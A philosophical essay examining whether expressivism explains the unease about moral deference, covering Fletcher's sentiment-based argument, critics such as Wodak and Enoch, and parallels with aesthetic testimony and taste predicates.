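- SDD ("sentiments deference denial"): it is impossible to form desire-like moral sentiments, such as anger, blame, guilt or resentment, on the basis of pure, direct testimony.
- SDD*: it is at least difficult to form them on that basis.

If moral judgments are sentiments of this kind, SDD implies that pure, direct moral deference never happens, and SDD* implies that it is hard.

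He argues for these claims partly by elimination. Sentiments are neither true nor false, so a speaker who wants you to have one can't recommend it as true. At most she can tell you that it would be good to have or that it is appropriate. But you can't resent a stranger at will, even if doing so would avert a disaster or get you tenure. And if a friend says only that you ought to love somebody, or that anger at him is appropriate, you won't feel love or anger because she said so.

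One premise of the argument is awkward for a quasi-realist, who thinks that moral judgments can be true. If the judgment that boxing is wrong is a sentiment, and Ruth tells you that the judgment is true, she seems to have recommended a sentiment as true. The quasi-realist will have to rely instead on Fletcher's claims about the nature of sentiments.

### Why feelings are hard to borrow

Moral sentiments respond to how their objects seem. You resent a colleague because she left you with her share of the work, and it is hard to see how you could resent her if you had no idea of anything she had done. People also experience their sentiments as deserved. Someone who is disgusted by a man's discriminatory behaviour feels that the behaviour deserves disgust, and treats the disgust as evidence that he acted wrongly.

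Finally, people have only limited rational control over what they feel. Anger usually fades when you learn that the man who threw the punch was defending himself, or when you realise that your bad mood made a harmless remark sound like an insult. But guilt and resentment often outlast the beliefs that supported them. Feelings can also keep people from forming beliefs. Fletcher's example is that many people are reluctant or unable to believe they ought to give away much more of their income, because the belief clashes with how they feel.

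In *Isolated Moral Testimony*, your friend says only that her cousin did something immoral. You may now know that you would be angry if you heard what he did, but that is different from being angry, and so far you have nothing to be angry about. If you imagine that he stole from his mother, you may well get angry, but then you are no longer relying on your friend's word alone. On the noncognitivist account, you do not yet judge that he acted wrongly, even if you sincerely say that he did.

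In *Change of Mind*, you think the death penalty is permissible. Executions leave you untroubled, and this seems to you the right way to feel, given what they are and who suffers them. Your friend then tells you that the death penalty is wrong. You know as much about executions as she does, so ignorance isn't what makes it hard to adopt her attitude. She tells you nothing new about executions or about yourself, such as that someone has been manipulating your feelings. You still have your old feelings and all your apparent grounds for them. Even if she convinces you that you ought to feel differently, the feelings may persist, just as a food can still disgust you after a critic has told you it is delicious.

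Fletcher says less about the version in which you start out undecided, although it is the better test because you have no settled feeling to overcome. You may feel both horror at the execution and anger on behalf of the murdered person's family, and you know enough about the practice to feel either strongly. A trusted friend's remark might well settle your view. Fletcher could answer that the remark would only draw out feelings you had for your own reasons, so this would not be direct deference. That seems right, but it makes the undecided person's change of mind look much less strange than the account requires.

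The account also implies that deferring about what is permissible should generally seem less odd than deferring about what is wrong. When Andy accepts on Susan's word that birth control is permissible, he doesn't need any of the feelings on Fletcher's list, since thinking something permissible seems to involve *not* blaming people for it. If he never blamed anyone for using birth control, he has no feeling to acquire or lose. This may be partly right, since "There's nothing wrong with watching boxing. Ruth told me" sounds a little more natural than the opposite verdict would. But it still sounds strange, and the difficulty of acquiring blame can't explain why.

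Hyun objects that the account predicts unease in cases that hardly bother anyone. The drunk man in the bar can learn from the designated driver's answer only that guilt would be good to have or is appropriate. If learning this can't make a sober person feel guilty, it can't make him feel guilty either. The same goes for the four-year-old whose father tells her that stealing is wrong. If difficulty in forming sentiments causes the unease, the man's and the girl's deference should seem as odd as anyone else's.

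This is a good objection to the argument by elimination, but Fletcher's account of sentiments gives him a partial answer. The drunk man knows what he said and can see that his friend is hurt. He also knows that drink has dulled his reactions, and Fletcher allows that sentiments change when people learn such things about themselves. The driver's answer can therefore prompt guilt that the man would have felt if he were sober. This answer works less well for the child. She knows that she grabbed the toy, and her father's scolding conveys his disapproval as well as his opinion. But an adult could also know what she had done and hear disapproval in a friend's voice, and her deference would still seem odd.

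### What people say when they have deferred

Fletcher takes the odd sound of "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" as evidence that something is odd about the deferrer's state of mind. He adds that if someone admitted to holding a moral view on another person's word, we would regard the view as half-hearted and expect her to drop it. We should expect this if she says the words without having the feeling they express. The remark doesn't sound odd just because it concerns a standard of correctness, since "*Soñoliento* means sleepy. Ruth told me" concerns the correct use of a Spanish word and sounds fine.

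Fletcher considers other explanations of the oddness. Listeners may doubt that moral experts exist or that anyone can identify them. They may also expect a person who calls something wrong to say what is wrong with it, so the remark may be odd only because it is uninformative. To rule out this last explanation, he has the listener ask "How do you know?" before the speaker mentions Ruth. The remark still sounds odd, even as an answer to that question. But this only partly rules out the explanation, because someone who asks how you know that boxing is wrong usually wants your reasons.

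A different kind of sentence tests the expressivist's premise more directly. "It's raining but I don't believe it's raining" is baffling, because the speaker expresses a belief and then disowns it. If "it's wrong to watch boxing" expresses disapproval in the same way, then "it's wrong to watch boxing but I don't disapprove of it" should be baffling too. Franzén notes in *Evaluative Discourse and Affective States of Mind* that such sentences are widely thought to be a problem for expressivists, because they don't seem as bad as the theory predicts. In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) present what they describe as the first formal empirical evidence of a connection between moral language and speakers' practical attitudes.

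A connection between moral judgment and attitude helps Fletcher, but it doesn't show that the judgment *is* the attitude. A realist could also expect the connection if people usually disapprove of what they believe to be wrong. In ordinary English, "I believe boxing is wrong because Ruth says so" sounds odd, but "I find boxing wrong because Ruth says so" sounds odder and barely makes sense. If believing boxing wrong were just disapproving of it, the two sentences should sound equally odd. The difference suggests that people distinguish between holding a moral view and having the response that normally goes with it, and that the response is harder to get from Ruth.

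### Hybrid theories and realists

Fletcher thinks other theories can use SDD* too. *Hybrid* theories hold that a moral judgment combines a belief with a desire-like sentiment. You can easily acquire the belief by trusting Ruth, but the sentiment doesn't come with it, so you have only part of a moral judgment. This fits the impression of half-heartedness better than pure noncognitivism does, since pure noncognitivism implies that without the sentiment you haven't made the judgment at all. Fletcher also adapts a related view from the philosopher Jon Tresan. On this view, moral judgments are beliefs, but a belief counts as a moral judgment only if a desire-like state accompanies it, much as a woman counts as an aunt only if she has a niece or nephew.

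Some realists can use SDD* as well. On the view Fletcher calls *realist-sentimentalism*, to judge an act wrong is to believe that it is fitting to resent the person who did it, and facts about which sentiments are fitting don't depend on what anyone feels. This view satisfies the definition of moral realism, and it allows people to pass on moral beliefs, and even moral knowledge, by testimony. The problem is that someone who accepts the testimony then believes that a feeling is fitting without having it.

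Fletcher compares the cousin case to hearing only that someone called Colin is admirable. You can believe this, and perhaps know it, but you won't admire Colin until you learn what is admirable about him. In the cousin case you know even less, since you don't know which negative feeling his act merits. In the death-penalty case, your beliefs and feelings were in harmony before your friend spoke. If you take her word, you come to think that blame is fitting but still feel none. Fletcher thinks this mismatch is at least discordant, perhaps irrational, and creates pressure to change the belief or the feeling. That could explain why we don't expect the new belief to last.

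Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, objects that people often make moral judgments without the fitting emotion and nobody minds. Someone may judge a calamity in a distant country terrible without being distraught. Someone else may be convinced by Peter Singer's arguments without having the feelings to match. Fletcher acknowledges such cases, including a person who convinces himself that eating meat is wrong but can't blame those who do it. He replies that deference needn't be the only source of discord between judgment and feeling. But if this discord explained the unease, we should feel similarly uneasy about how the man reached his view of meat, and we don't, since he worked it out for himself. Fileva concludes that the problem with deference is relying on other people's understanding or feelings, whatever one feels oneself.

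Fletcher could say that deference nearly always leaves a mismatch, whereas argument does so only sometimes, because you learn from an argument what is wrong with the act and so have something to be angry about. That would make deference worse on average, but it would not explain why deference seems worse than argument even when the resulting mismatch is the same.

Fletcher lists G. E. Moore, Philippa Foot, Peter Railton, David Brink and David Enoch as realists who reject realist-sentimentalism, and he expects the unease to be hardest to explain for realists who see no connection between moral judgments and sentiments. But a realist can deny that moral beliefs are *about* sentiments and still accept that the two usually go together, as Enoch does in *Moral Deference*. He thinks that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes morally required, because people ought to reduce their risk of acting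 wrongly, and he traces its fishiness to the emotions that usually go with moral judgments.

Enoch's explanation relies on a distinction between reacting to a wrong thing *de re*, for what it is, and reacting to it *de dicto*, under the description "wrong". A person who hates a war usually hates the bombing of towns or the lies that started it. If you learn only that the war is wrong, you have none of these things to react to. You can believe it without emotion, which seems cold, or be outraged at the war's wrongness as such, which seems odd. Either response would be unusual even if moral facts were exactly as Moore described them.

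The realists whom Fletcher excludes lose only one version of the explanation. They can't say that deference leaves you without a feeling that your own moral belief describes as fitting, but they can still say that decent people are angry at injustice, and that someone who believes something is unjust but isn't angry about it seems strange. That makes the unease more likely if realism is true, too, so SDD* gives expressivism only a slight advantage.

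### Impossible, difficult or irrational

Fletcher variously says that people *can't* form sentiments on someone's word, that doing so is *difficult*, and, in a footnote, that they can't do so *rationally*. These three claims lead to quite different conclusions.

If it is impossible to take up a sentiment on someone's word, and moral judgments are sentiments, then nobody has ever engaged in pure, direct moral deference. Fletcher notes that this would explain what is problematic about *apparent* moral deference, in which somebody claims to have made a judgment that she hasn't made, but strictly it wouldn't explain what is problematic about moral deference itself. But the impossibility claim is probably false. Suppose someone wakes up after a party with no memory of it and a friend tells her, "You behaved terribly last night." Many people in her position would feel shame at once. They might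 also start imagining what they had done, but they could feel the shame before that.

In *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, Wodak (2021) suggests that people reach the stronger claim by confusing what they *would* feel with what they *could* feel. He adds that blame is directed at both an agent and an act. He blames many chief executives for their companies' policies without knowing who they are, so blame doesn't require knowing much about the agent. It is unclear, then, why you couldn't blame someone you know for an act you know little about.

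The claim that it is difficult to take up an attitude on someone's word is much safer, but by itself it explains less, since learning Finnish is also difficult and nobody finds that suspicious. Hyun therefore supposes that people recognise, perhaps dimly, that the deferrer is attempting something she probably can't do, or has managed something rare and peculiar. An expressivist may not need to suppose this. If the attitude is hard to acquire this way, you will tend to fail when you try to imagine turning against boxing because Ruth said so, and the story will seem off whatever you think about metaethics. But this explains only why deference seems strange. If someone did come to disapprove of boxing on Ruth's word, there would be nothing wrong with that disapproval just because it had been hard to acquire.

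Fletcher's footnote comes closest to explaining why deference seems defective. It grants that being told an attitude is desirable may sometimes cause people to have it, and claims only that they can't *rationally* form it on those grounds alone. This claim requires a norm about what can justify a sentiment, which noncognitivism doesn't supply and a realist could also accept. This version of the claim is also the most vulnerable to Wodak's argument.

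### Whether Ruth's word is a reason to disapprove

Wodak argues that moral testimony gives people reasons, sometimes strong ones, to approve or disapprove. He chooses these attitudes because they are "thin" and so should be easier to form on someone's word than blame or aesthetic appreciation. They still involve feeling, since he says approval consists partly of a warm, fuzzy feeling.

Philosophers who deny that testimony gives such reasons often compare someone who relies on testimony with someone who has seen or heard the thing for herself. Wodak thinks this is like testing whether burnt toast causes cancer by comparing people who eat it with people who smoke a pack of cigarettes a day. Burnt toast may be dangerous even if the people who eat it get less cancer than the smokers. The right comparison is with people who are as similar as possible but don't eat burnt toast. Wodak therefore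 uses *minimal pairs*, cases that differ only in the factor being tested. In each of his four moral cases, somebody tells you about an act and you disapprove of it, knowing how reliable your informant is.

| Informant | What the informant saw someone do | Reliability | Your reason to disapprove, according to Wodak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wei | "something wrong" | High | Some |
| Xiao | "something" | High | Less than in Wei's case |
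| Ying | "something wrong" | Fair | Less than in Wei's case |
| Zhao | something "evil, monstrous, reprehensible" | Extremely high | Much more than in Wei's case |

The cases of Wei and Xiao differ only in the word "wrong". If you have less reason to disapprove in Xiao's case, then that word must give you some reason to disapprove in Wei's. Wei and Ying differ in reliability, and comparing them leads to the same conclusion. If Ying gives you less reason to disapprove than Wei does, then Wei must give you some, because you can't have less than no reason.

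This method is meant to correct the mistake of treating a weak reason as no reason at all. Wodak illustrates the mistake with an example from Schroeder. You see Tom leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off, and then you learn that he has an identical twin. You still have some reason to think Tom stole a book, since learning of a third identical brother would leave you with even less, but it is natural to say that you have none. In the same way, Wei's word may seem worthless compared with seeing the act yourself, but not compared with Xiao's word.

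Wodak uses Zhao's case to argue that the reasons can be strong. If Wei's word counts for something, Zhao's should count for much more, because Zhao is even more reliable and uses stronger words. Wodak sees no principled limit on how strong the reasons can get. He adds that philosophers exaggerate what ordinary first-hand judgment involves, since people rarely study a misdeed at length before disapproving of it. If a glimpse of a man kicking a dog can justify disapproval, it would be surprising if Zhao's word never could.

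Some philosophers object to Wodak with a case about laughter. Scar tells Shenzi a hilarious joke, and she laughs. Shenzi tells Banzai that Scar said something funny, and Banzai laughs. Banzai tells Ed only that Scar said something, and Ed laughs. Laughing isn't a reasonable response to a bare report that a joke was funny. Yet Banzai's case and Ed's form a minimal pair, so Wodak's method might seem to imply that Banzai had some reason to laugh. Wodak replies that minimal pairs only reveal intuitions and don't automatically generate reasons, and he has no intuition that Ed had less reason to laugh than Banzai. His opponents can say that they have no such intuition about Wei and Xiao either, but then they have to say the same about Ying and Zhao.

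He also considers two ways to explain the intuitions away. One is that there may be no reason for disapproving in Wei's case, only more reason against doing so in the cases of Xiao and Ying. Beliefs can differ in this way. If Adele and Belle hear only that the Mona Lisa is in France, and Adele infers that it is in Germany and Belle that it is in Berlin, there is no reason for either belief, but Belle's is worse because it claims more. In Wodak's cases, however, you have exactly the same attitude each time. A greater reason against disapproving in Xiao's case also wouldn't explain why Zhao's word seems better than Wei's.

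The other proposal is that disapproving on Xiao's word is less *rational*, because it coheres less well with your other attitudes, and that people mistake this for having less reason to disapprove. Wodak replies that your attitude and its background are the same in every case, so it is unclear why coherence would vary. He also describes a sceptic who believes an expert despite thinking that testimony is never a good basis for belief. She is less coherent than someone who happily relies on a much less reliable informant, but she seems to have *more* reason for her belief. So people can apparently tell coherence and reasons apart.

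Wodak doesn't discuss what seems the most serious alternative, that the intuitions may track only how likely it is that the act merits disapproval. Wei's word makes this more likely than Xiao's does, and Zhao's makes it more likely still. But learning that an act probably merits disapproval isn't the same as having a reason to disapprove now. Shenzi's report makes it much more likely that Scar's joke merits laughter, but Banzai has no reason to laugh until he hears the joke. Whether testimony can give someone a reason to disapprove therefore depends on whether disapproval is more like laughter or more like belief, since evidence that p is true is already a reason to believe p. Disapproval seems to lie somewhere between them, and closer to laughter the more feeling it involves.

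Wodak's argument, if it succeeds, undermines the claim that it is irrational to form sentiments on someone's word. SDD* could still be true, because people often find it hard to feel what they have good reason to feel, such as gratitude towards a generous but annoying aunt. But the difficulty would then be a worse explanation of the unease. If Wei gives you good reason to disapprove and you can't, you have failed, and someone who manages it has done better than you. Yet it is the person who successfully defers who seems odd to people. Wodak makes a related complaint about Enoch and Fletcher, who both explain why it is odd to adopt a moral belief on testimony by saying that it is odd to adopt the emotion that way. If testimony gives good reasons for the emotion, the oddness of adopting it on testimony also needs explaining.

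### Plans and norms

The argument so far has been about feelings, but some expressivists think moral judgments are attitudes of other kinds. Hyun points out that Fletcher's account isn't available to Allan Gibbard, since neither accepting a norm nor having a plan is a moral sentiment. Fletcher is unsure whether any form of noncognitivism would make an analogue of SDD or SDD* false. Plans look like a good candidate. When a friend says "Don't take the tunnel today", you can decide to take the bridge without asking why.

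Gibbard's theory allows a person to adopt a plan on someone else's word. Kurth (2014) explains in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that a person can plan what to do and can also plan *how to plan*. You might plan to rely on your own judgment when you are calm and, when you are nervous, to adopt whatever plan is recommended by someone you trust, such as a spiritual guru. This also lets Gibbard describe what Kurth calls an innocent mistake. For example, you go to the shore for your holiday because a trusted adviser told you to, but I think you should have gone to the mountains. I can grant that your plan made sense, given whom you trusted, while thinking that you trusted a bad adviser.

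An expressivist might try to explain the unease by looking at when people adopt plans on advice. In Kurth's examples, people turn to advisers when they doubt their own judgment, whereas in pure moral deference you have no special reason to doubt yours. When you are confident, he says, the plan you reached yourself overrides the one you would have adopted on advice. So perhaps a confident person who defers is violating her own plans. But the same would be true of a confident person who defers about arithmetic or the route to the airport, so this doesn't explain why *moral* deference seems worse. Nor does it explain the unease when the person deferring is undecided about the death penalty.

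Ordinary advice may be a misleading guide to how easily people borrow plans. The friend who warns you about the tunnel probably knows about a traffic jam, and you already want to arrive on time, so taking the advice is like deferring to someone who knows more of the facts. A fairer comparison would be a friend who knows no more than you do about your job, savings and prospects, and tells you to resign. You could do it, just as people in religious orders promise to obey a superior's decisions about their lives and many keep the promise. Resigning on her word alone might be foolish, but it wouldn't be psychologically difficult in the way that resenting someone on request is.

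Intentions are as hard to adopt as feelings in one respect. Fletcher cites a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a mild toxin tomorrow afternoon. You would have the money before the afternoon, and you wouldn't need to drink the toxin to get it. Knowing this, you would find it hard to form the intention, because you would have no reason to drink. So you can't adopt an intention just because it would be good to have it, but you can adopt one because someone you trust says that the *action* would be good. Being told by someone you trust that a person deserves your anger, however, often isn't enough to make you angry. Fletcher's argument by elimination therefore applies only partly to plans.

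Accepting a norm seems at least as easy as adopting a plan. A new nurse can accept a hospital's rules about confidentiality on a senior colleague's word and follow them conscientiously before she understands them all. So if moral judgments were acceptances of norms or plans, moral deference shouldn't be particularly hard. Noncognitivism by itself, then, wouldn't predict the unease.

But Gibbard still has a reply to Hyun. The norms in his 1990 theory are about when guilt and resentment make sense. You might accept such norms about boxing on Ruth's word and find that you don't resent anyone who watches it. Your feelings would then fail to match the norms you accept, just as the realist-sentimentalist says they would fail to match your beliefs. Gibbard's later theory gives a similar result, because plans in that theory can be about what to feel, and you could plan to resent people and then fail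 to do it.

This explanation has the same weakness as the realist's. Someone who comes to accept the norms by following an argument may be just as unable to feel the resentment, yet nobody thinks he has formed his view in the wrong way. Gibbard can therefore explain the unease about as well as a realist-sentimentalist can. An expressivist who wants to do better has to identify moral judgments with the feelings themselves. He then has to say what the man who has argued himself out of eating meat is thinking when he doesn't blame his friends for eating it.

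## The parallel with judgments of beauty and taste

Judgments of beauty could support an expressivist who identifies moral judgments with feelings. "This painting is beautiful. Ruth told me" sounds strange in much the same way as "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me", and judging a painting beautiful plausibly involves some feeling about it. The expressivist could then say that both remarks sound strange because Ruth's testimony doesn't give the speaker the relevant feeling. An explanation that appeals to something special about morality, such as the importance of doing the right thing for the right reasons, would need a separate explanation for the remark about the painting.

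Deference about beauty and deference about morality may be odd for different reasons. It is also odd to take someone's word for whether you are bored, but that doesn't show that it is odd for the same reason as moral deference. So the parallel helps expressivists only if deference about beauty and moral deference are odd for the same reason, and that reason is a missing feeling.

### Kant and the acquaintance principle

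Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of pessimism about aesthetic testimony in 1790, in section 33 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. Kant says that a man who doesn't find a building, a view or a poem beautiful won't let "even a hundred voices" praising it push him into approving of it inwardly, though he may pretend to like it so that people don't think he lacks taste. Fletcher connects this with Kant's view that a judgment of beauty can rest only on a particular kind of pleasure in the object. Other people's praise doesn't give you that pleasure, so you can't base a judgment of beauty on their praise.

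Kant's man knows the building or the poem, so he resembles the person in *Change of Mind*, who already has all the facts about the death penalty. Later discussions mostly concern people who have never encountered the object. According to the *acquaintance principle*, which philosophers usually trace to Richard Wollheim, you have a right to an aesthetic belief only if you have experienced the object yourself. Most people take this as a limit on knowledge. You can read in a guidebook that St Mark's Basilica is beautiful, but you can't know that it is until you have seen it, or perhaps a photograph of it.

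The principle is hard to defend in this form. Briesen (2023), in *The Acquaintance Inference and Hybrid Expressivism*, imagines that you and a friend have agreed more than a thousand times about whether something is beautiful. Your friend now tells you that an object you haven't seen is beautiful. If you were 50% confident of this before, you should be more confident now, and Briesen sees no reason your confidence couldn't rise high enough for knowledge. Some philosophers also offer works of conceptual art as counterexamples, presumably because a good description can tell you most of what matters about them. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends the principle against such cases.

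Fletcher asks how much acquaintance the principle requires. If it requires a lot, people know much less about beauty than they seem to. If a glimpse is enough, it is puzzling that a glimpse is so much better than a well-informed report. He suggests that the principle seems plausible because people need some impression of an object before they can respond to it with feeling, and that they need only as much acquaintance as makes this response possible. This also explains why it would be odd for Kant's man to give in to the hundred voices, even though he satisfies the principle.

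Present-day pessimists disagree about how far the problem extends. Robert Hopkins holds that you have no right to an aesthetic belief unless you grasp the grounds for it, and he thinks pessimists about moral testimony should say the same about moral beliefs. Daniel Whiting and Errol Lord both hold that a critic's praise gives you no reason to feel approval of a song you haven't heard. Wodak disputes this, as he does the parallel claim about misdeeds. Whiting thinks it is also irrational to *believe* that the song is beautiful solely on the critic's word, but Lord has argued against him. If Lord is right, testimony can support a belief without supporting the feeling that normally goes with it.

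### "Tasty, but I haven't tried it"

Some of the best evidence about these judgments comes from ordinary sentences. "The lobster is tasty, but I haven't tried it" sounds wrong, while "The lobster contains cardamom, but I haven't tried it" is fine. In 2014 the philosopher Dilip Ninan called this effect the *acquaintance inference*, because listeners infer that anyone who calls a food tasty has tasted it. People relying on hearsay have to hedge and say that the lobster must be tasty, or is supposed to be.

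The inference is unusually hard to cancel. If you answer a party invitation with "I have to work", your host will infer that you aren't coming, though you can add "but I'll come anyway" without sounding confused. "The lobster is tasty, but I haven't tried it" does sound confused. The inference also survives negation, since someone who says that the lobster is *not* tasty seems to have tried it too. But it disappears in "If the lobster is tasty, we should eat there."

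Ninan's 2014 explanation combined two rules, that people should assert only what they know and that they can't know a food is tasty without tasting it. Franzén (2018), in *Aesthetic Evaluation and First-Hand Experience*, objects that "I'm certain that the novel is wonderful, but I haven't read it" sounds fine, even though nobody should be certain of something they are in no position to know. Saying that beauty and taste are matters of perception or reaction doesn't help either. Colour is a matter of how things look, but you can say that Barack Obama's car is black without having seen it. Being poisonous is a matter of what a substance does to people, but you can call arsenic poisonous without having tasted it.

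Jon Robson, who is more optimistic about aesthetic testimony, proposes that people who make aesthetic claims are signalling traits that evolution favoured. This would explain why such a claim sounds wrong from someone who lacks first-hand experience of the thing she is judging, even if she could justifiably believe it. Briesen replies that claims about mountain views and bicycles sound wrong in the same way, so an explanation that works only for art is too narrow.

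Franzén's own explanation is expressivist. Calling lobster tasty expresses liking its taste, just as thanking someone expresses gratitude. You can't like the taste of something you haven't tasted, so the remark about the lobster expresses an attitude that the speaker then admits she can't have. The explanation fits the fact that "I love this novel, but I've never read it" also sounds wrong, although that sentence is explicitly about the speaker. It also explains why people can use "I like the taste of these lobster rolls!" for much the same purpose in conversation as "These lobster rolls are tasty."

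Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, replaces his earlier explanation with a precise version of this one. Suppose you liked the crème caramel and disliked the sponge cake, but haven't tried the apple tart. Your record of tastes has one gap, which can be filled in two ways, with the tart as delicious or as not delicious. You may assert a sentence about taste only if it holds on every way of filling the gaps. "The tart is delicious" and "The tart is not delicious" both fail this test, but "Either the tart is delicious or it isn't" passes, as it should.

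Ninan calls his theory *lightweight* expressivism because it is compatible with several accounts of what makes "The tart is delicious" true. The rule covers only when you may assert the sentence. You can believe the tart is delicious without having tried it, for example because everyone at the party is raving about it.

This fact about belief is a problem for the usual kind of expressivist. Gibbard says that he really does believe that pain is bad, and that on his theory this belief consists in the attitude that the sentence "Pain is bad" expresses. If believing that a novel is wonderful likewise consisted in the feeling that "This novel is wonderful" expresses, nobody could believe it without having read the novel. But "I believe the novel is wonderful, but I haven't read it" is a perfectly good sentence. Franzén therefore concludes that the acquaintance inference supports what expressivists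 say about aesthetic speech but counts against what they usually say about aesthetic belief. According to the expressivist explanation of the unease, people can't easily come to think boxing wrong on Ruth's word, not just say that it is, so the explanation needs the claim about belief.

Briesen's answer is a hybrid theory. On his account, someone who says "This is beautiful" both asserts that the object has a certain property and expresses the state that she could also express with "Oh, how beautiful!" The assertion explains why the word works normally in arguments. From "If the vase is beautiful, Erica will buy it" and "The vase is beautiful", it follows that Erica will buy it, although someone who says only the first sentence expresses no feeling about the vase. The assertion also explains why, if you learned that you had swallowed a drug that alters perception, you would withdraw your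 praise and say only "It seems beautiful to me". By contrast, you needn't take back an "Ouch!" because a drug had lowered your tolerance of pain.

On this theory, you can come to believe that a painting is beautiful because Ruth says so, but you aren't entitled to say it yourself without a hedge. Someone who thinks that beauty is a real property of paintings can accept this theory. The acquaintance inference also may not have much to do with evaluation. Ninan notes that "The soup tastes like it contains saffron" suggests that the speaker has tried the soup, even though the sentence expresses neither liking nor dislike.

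### Whether "wrong" works like "tasty"

Moral sentences don't show the same effect. "Murder is wrong, but I've never witnessed one" sounds fine. Willer and Kennedy (2019), in *Assertion, Expression, Experience*, point to a looser similarity. "Tax fraud is wrong, but I have no opinion about committing it" sounds strange, while the same sentence with "illegal" doesn't. Someone who has no opinion about refusing to tip for bad service, but knows that everybody else disapproves of it, can more comfortably say that it "must be wrong" than that it "is wrong". So calling something wrong implies that you have taken a stance on it, much as calling something tasty implies that you have tried it. Willer and Kennedy admit that the parallel is imperfect.

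A cognitivist can explain their examples too. Anyone who believes that tax fraud is wrong has an opinion about committing it, whether that opinion is a belief or a feeling. A better test is whether people can call something wrong and deny having the attitude. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén asked English speakers whether sentences like "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" made sense. They also used sentences about volunteering, eating meat and "what she did", so that people's views about murder wouldn't determine the results. Excluding people who were insensitive to Moore's paradox ("Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong") left 48 participants in their first main experiment.

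Participants accepted the first-person sentences about disapproval less often than matching sentences about someone else, such as "Murder is wrong but Bill doesn't disapprove of it". But the difference was smaller than with "think", and their answers about the first-person sentences didn't differ significantly from an even split. Some participants may have taken "wrong" to mean wrong in society's eyes. In another experiment, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén added "that's my opinion" after the moral claim, and significantly fewer than half of the answers accepted the first-person sentences. The philosopher Jack Woods's example "Broccoli is delicious but I don't like it" sounds bad even without such an addition.

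| Sentence | How it sounds |
| --- | --- |
| "Lobster is tasty, but I've never tried it" | Wrong |
| "I believe lobster is tasty, but I've never tried it" | Fine |
| "Murder is wrong, but I've never witnessed one" | Fine |
| "Murder is wrong, but I have no opinion about committing it" | Wrong |
| "Murder is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" | Opinions differ |

In *Expressive inferences & mighty obstacles*, Soria-Ruiz tries to cover both taste words and moral words by extending Ninan's theory. He gives each speaker a second record, listing the acts she approves or disapproves of, with gaps for those on which she has taken no stance. This describes the sentences well, but the gaps in the two records are filled differently. You can fill a gap in your record of tastes only by eating the food yourself. You fill a gap in your moral record by taking a stance, and the linguistic evidence doesn't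 rule out taking one because Ruth did. The dispute about moral deference is over whether you can do that, so this evidence doesn't settle it.

### Fletcher's extension to beauty and well-being

Fletcher's argument for a common cause relies on which kinds of deference seem odd. He adds *prudential* deference, or deference about what is good for you. People defer to doctors all the time, but Fletcher replies that they usually defer only about the means to something they already want, much as people defer to a criminologist about deterrence. It would be stranger to let your doctor decide whether you would be better off giving up athletic achievement for slightly better health. It would also be strange to take someone's word that knowledge is not good for you for its own sake.

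Deference about standards isn't always odd, however. Whether someone knows something arguably depends on standards of good evidence, but "Hilary knows a lot about economics. Ruth told me" sounds fine, as does taking Ruth's word for what a Spanish word means. Fletcher thinks this is because judgments about beauty, well-being and right and wrong are closely connected with feelings that people can't easily acquire from testimony, while judgments about knowledge and meaning are not. If so, deference about whether something is admirable, loveable, sexy, disgusting or shameful should also seem odd, and he thinks it does.

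The predictions are only partly right. It seems odd to call a stranger loveable because Ruth says so. But "Don't order the soup. It's disgusting. Ruth told me" is an ordinary warning. Listeners hear it as passing on Ruth's reaction, which is useful because they would probably react as she did. Coming to feel disgust on someone else's word is at least as hard as coming to feel blame that way, so that difficulty doesn't make all such deference sound odd.

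The prudential cases have a rival explanation. How much you would mind giving up athletics depends partly on what you care about, which you probably know better than your doctor does. So deferring to her may be odd for the same reason as deferring to someone else about whether you are bored. Fletcher mentions this kind of objection in a footnote but doesn't discuss it.

Even if all his examples have a common cause, that cause would be SDD*, the difficulty of forming sentiments on someone's word. Hybrid theorists and some realists can appeal to SDD* too, so the parallel is weak support for expressivism in particular.

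### Where beauty and morality differ

Ninan traces the acquaintance inference to another remark of Kant's, about food. Someone may list all the ingredients of a dish and point out that you like each of them, but you will still taste it before you judge it. By contrast, if someone tells you that a man poisoned his aunt for her money, you can condemn him without having seen it happen. Fletcher replies that morality has its own acquaintance requirement, because it is hard to judge an act wrong if you don't know what it was. But a description is enough to meet that requirement. In *Isolated Moral Testimony*, your friend could remove most of the oddness by finishing her sentence about her cousin, whereas no description of a painting would replace seeing it.

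The consequences of a mistake are different too. If Ruth is wrong about a film, you waste an evening, but if she is wrong about euthanasia, somebody else may suffer or die. The risk to others could make people more cautious about moral deference whether or not expressivism is true. But as Enoch argues, it can also be a reason to defer if Ruth is less likely to be wrong than you are. Moral decisions also can't always wait. You can usually put off judging a painting until you have seen it, while a family deciding whether to turn off a relative's ventilator may have to choose today.

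People constantly act on aesthetic testimony, and even a pessimist like Hopkins sees nothing wrong with this. You can choose a film because the critics loved it, and watching it is a good way to find out whether they were right. Turning back from the boxing match on Ruth's word doesn't let you check her verdict in a similar way.

Seeing a painting is better than hearing about it, but Wodak, citing Julia Driver, notes that this need not make deference defective. Believing that a film is good because the critics say so seems, if anything, less objectionable than believing that boxing is wrong because Ruth says so. If a missing feeling were the main problem, we would expect the opposite, since feelings are more central to judgments of beauty than to judgments of right and wrong.

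An expressivist could reply that someone who believes the critics only expects to enjoy the film and hasn't yet judged it good. That is plausible for films, but it doesn't work for someone who has heard Wagner's operas several times, felt nothing, and still believes they are beautiful because so many musicians say so. He no longer expects to enjoy them. Kant would deny that he has made a judgment of beauty, but most people would probably find him modest. They would be more troubled if he had thought carefully about the death penalty, seen nothing wrong with it, and condemned it because his friends did.

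The parallel therefore makes it somewhat more likely that "It's wrong. Ruth told me" sounds odd partly because the speaker lacks a feeling. It gives much less support to the view that judging something wrong consists in having that feeling, and expressivists still have to explain why people accept critics' word about beauty more readily than Ruth's about boxing.

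## Whether expressivists can make sense of legitimate moral deference

Some moral deference seems sensible. A four-year-old should believe her father when he tells her that stealing is wrong, rather than keep taking toys until she works it out for herself. An expressivist who explains why it is odd to turn against boxing on Ruth's word also has to explain what the girl gets from her father's word and why her deference isn't odd.

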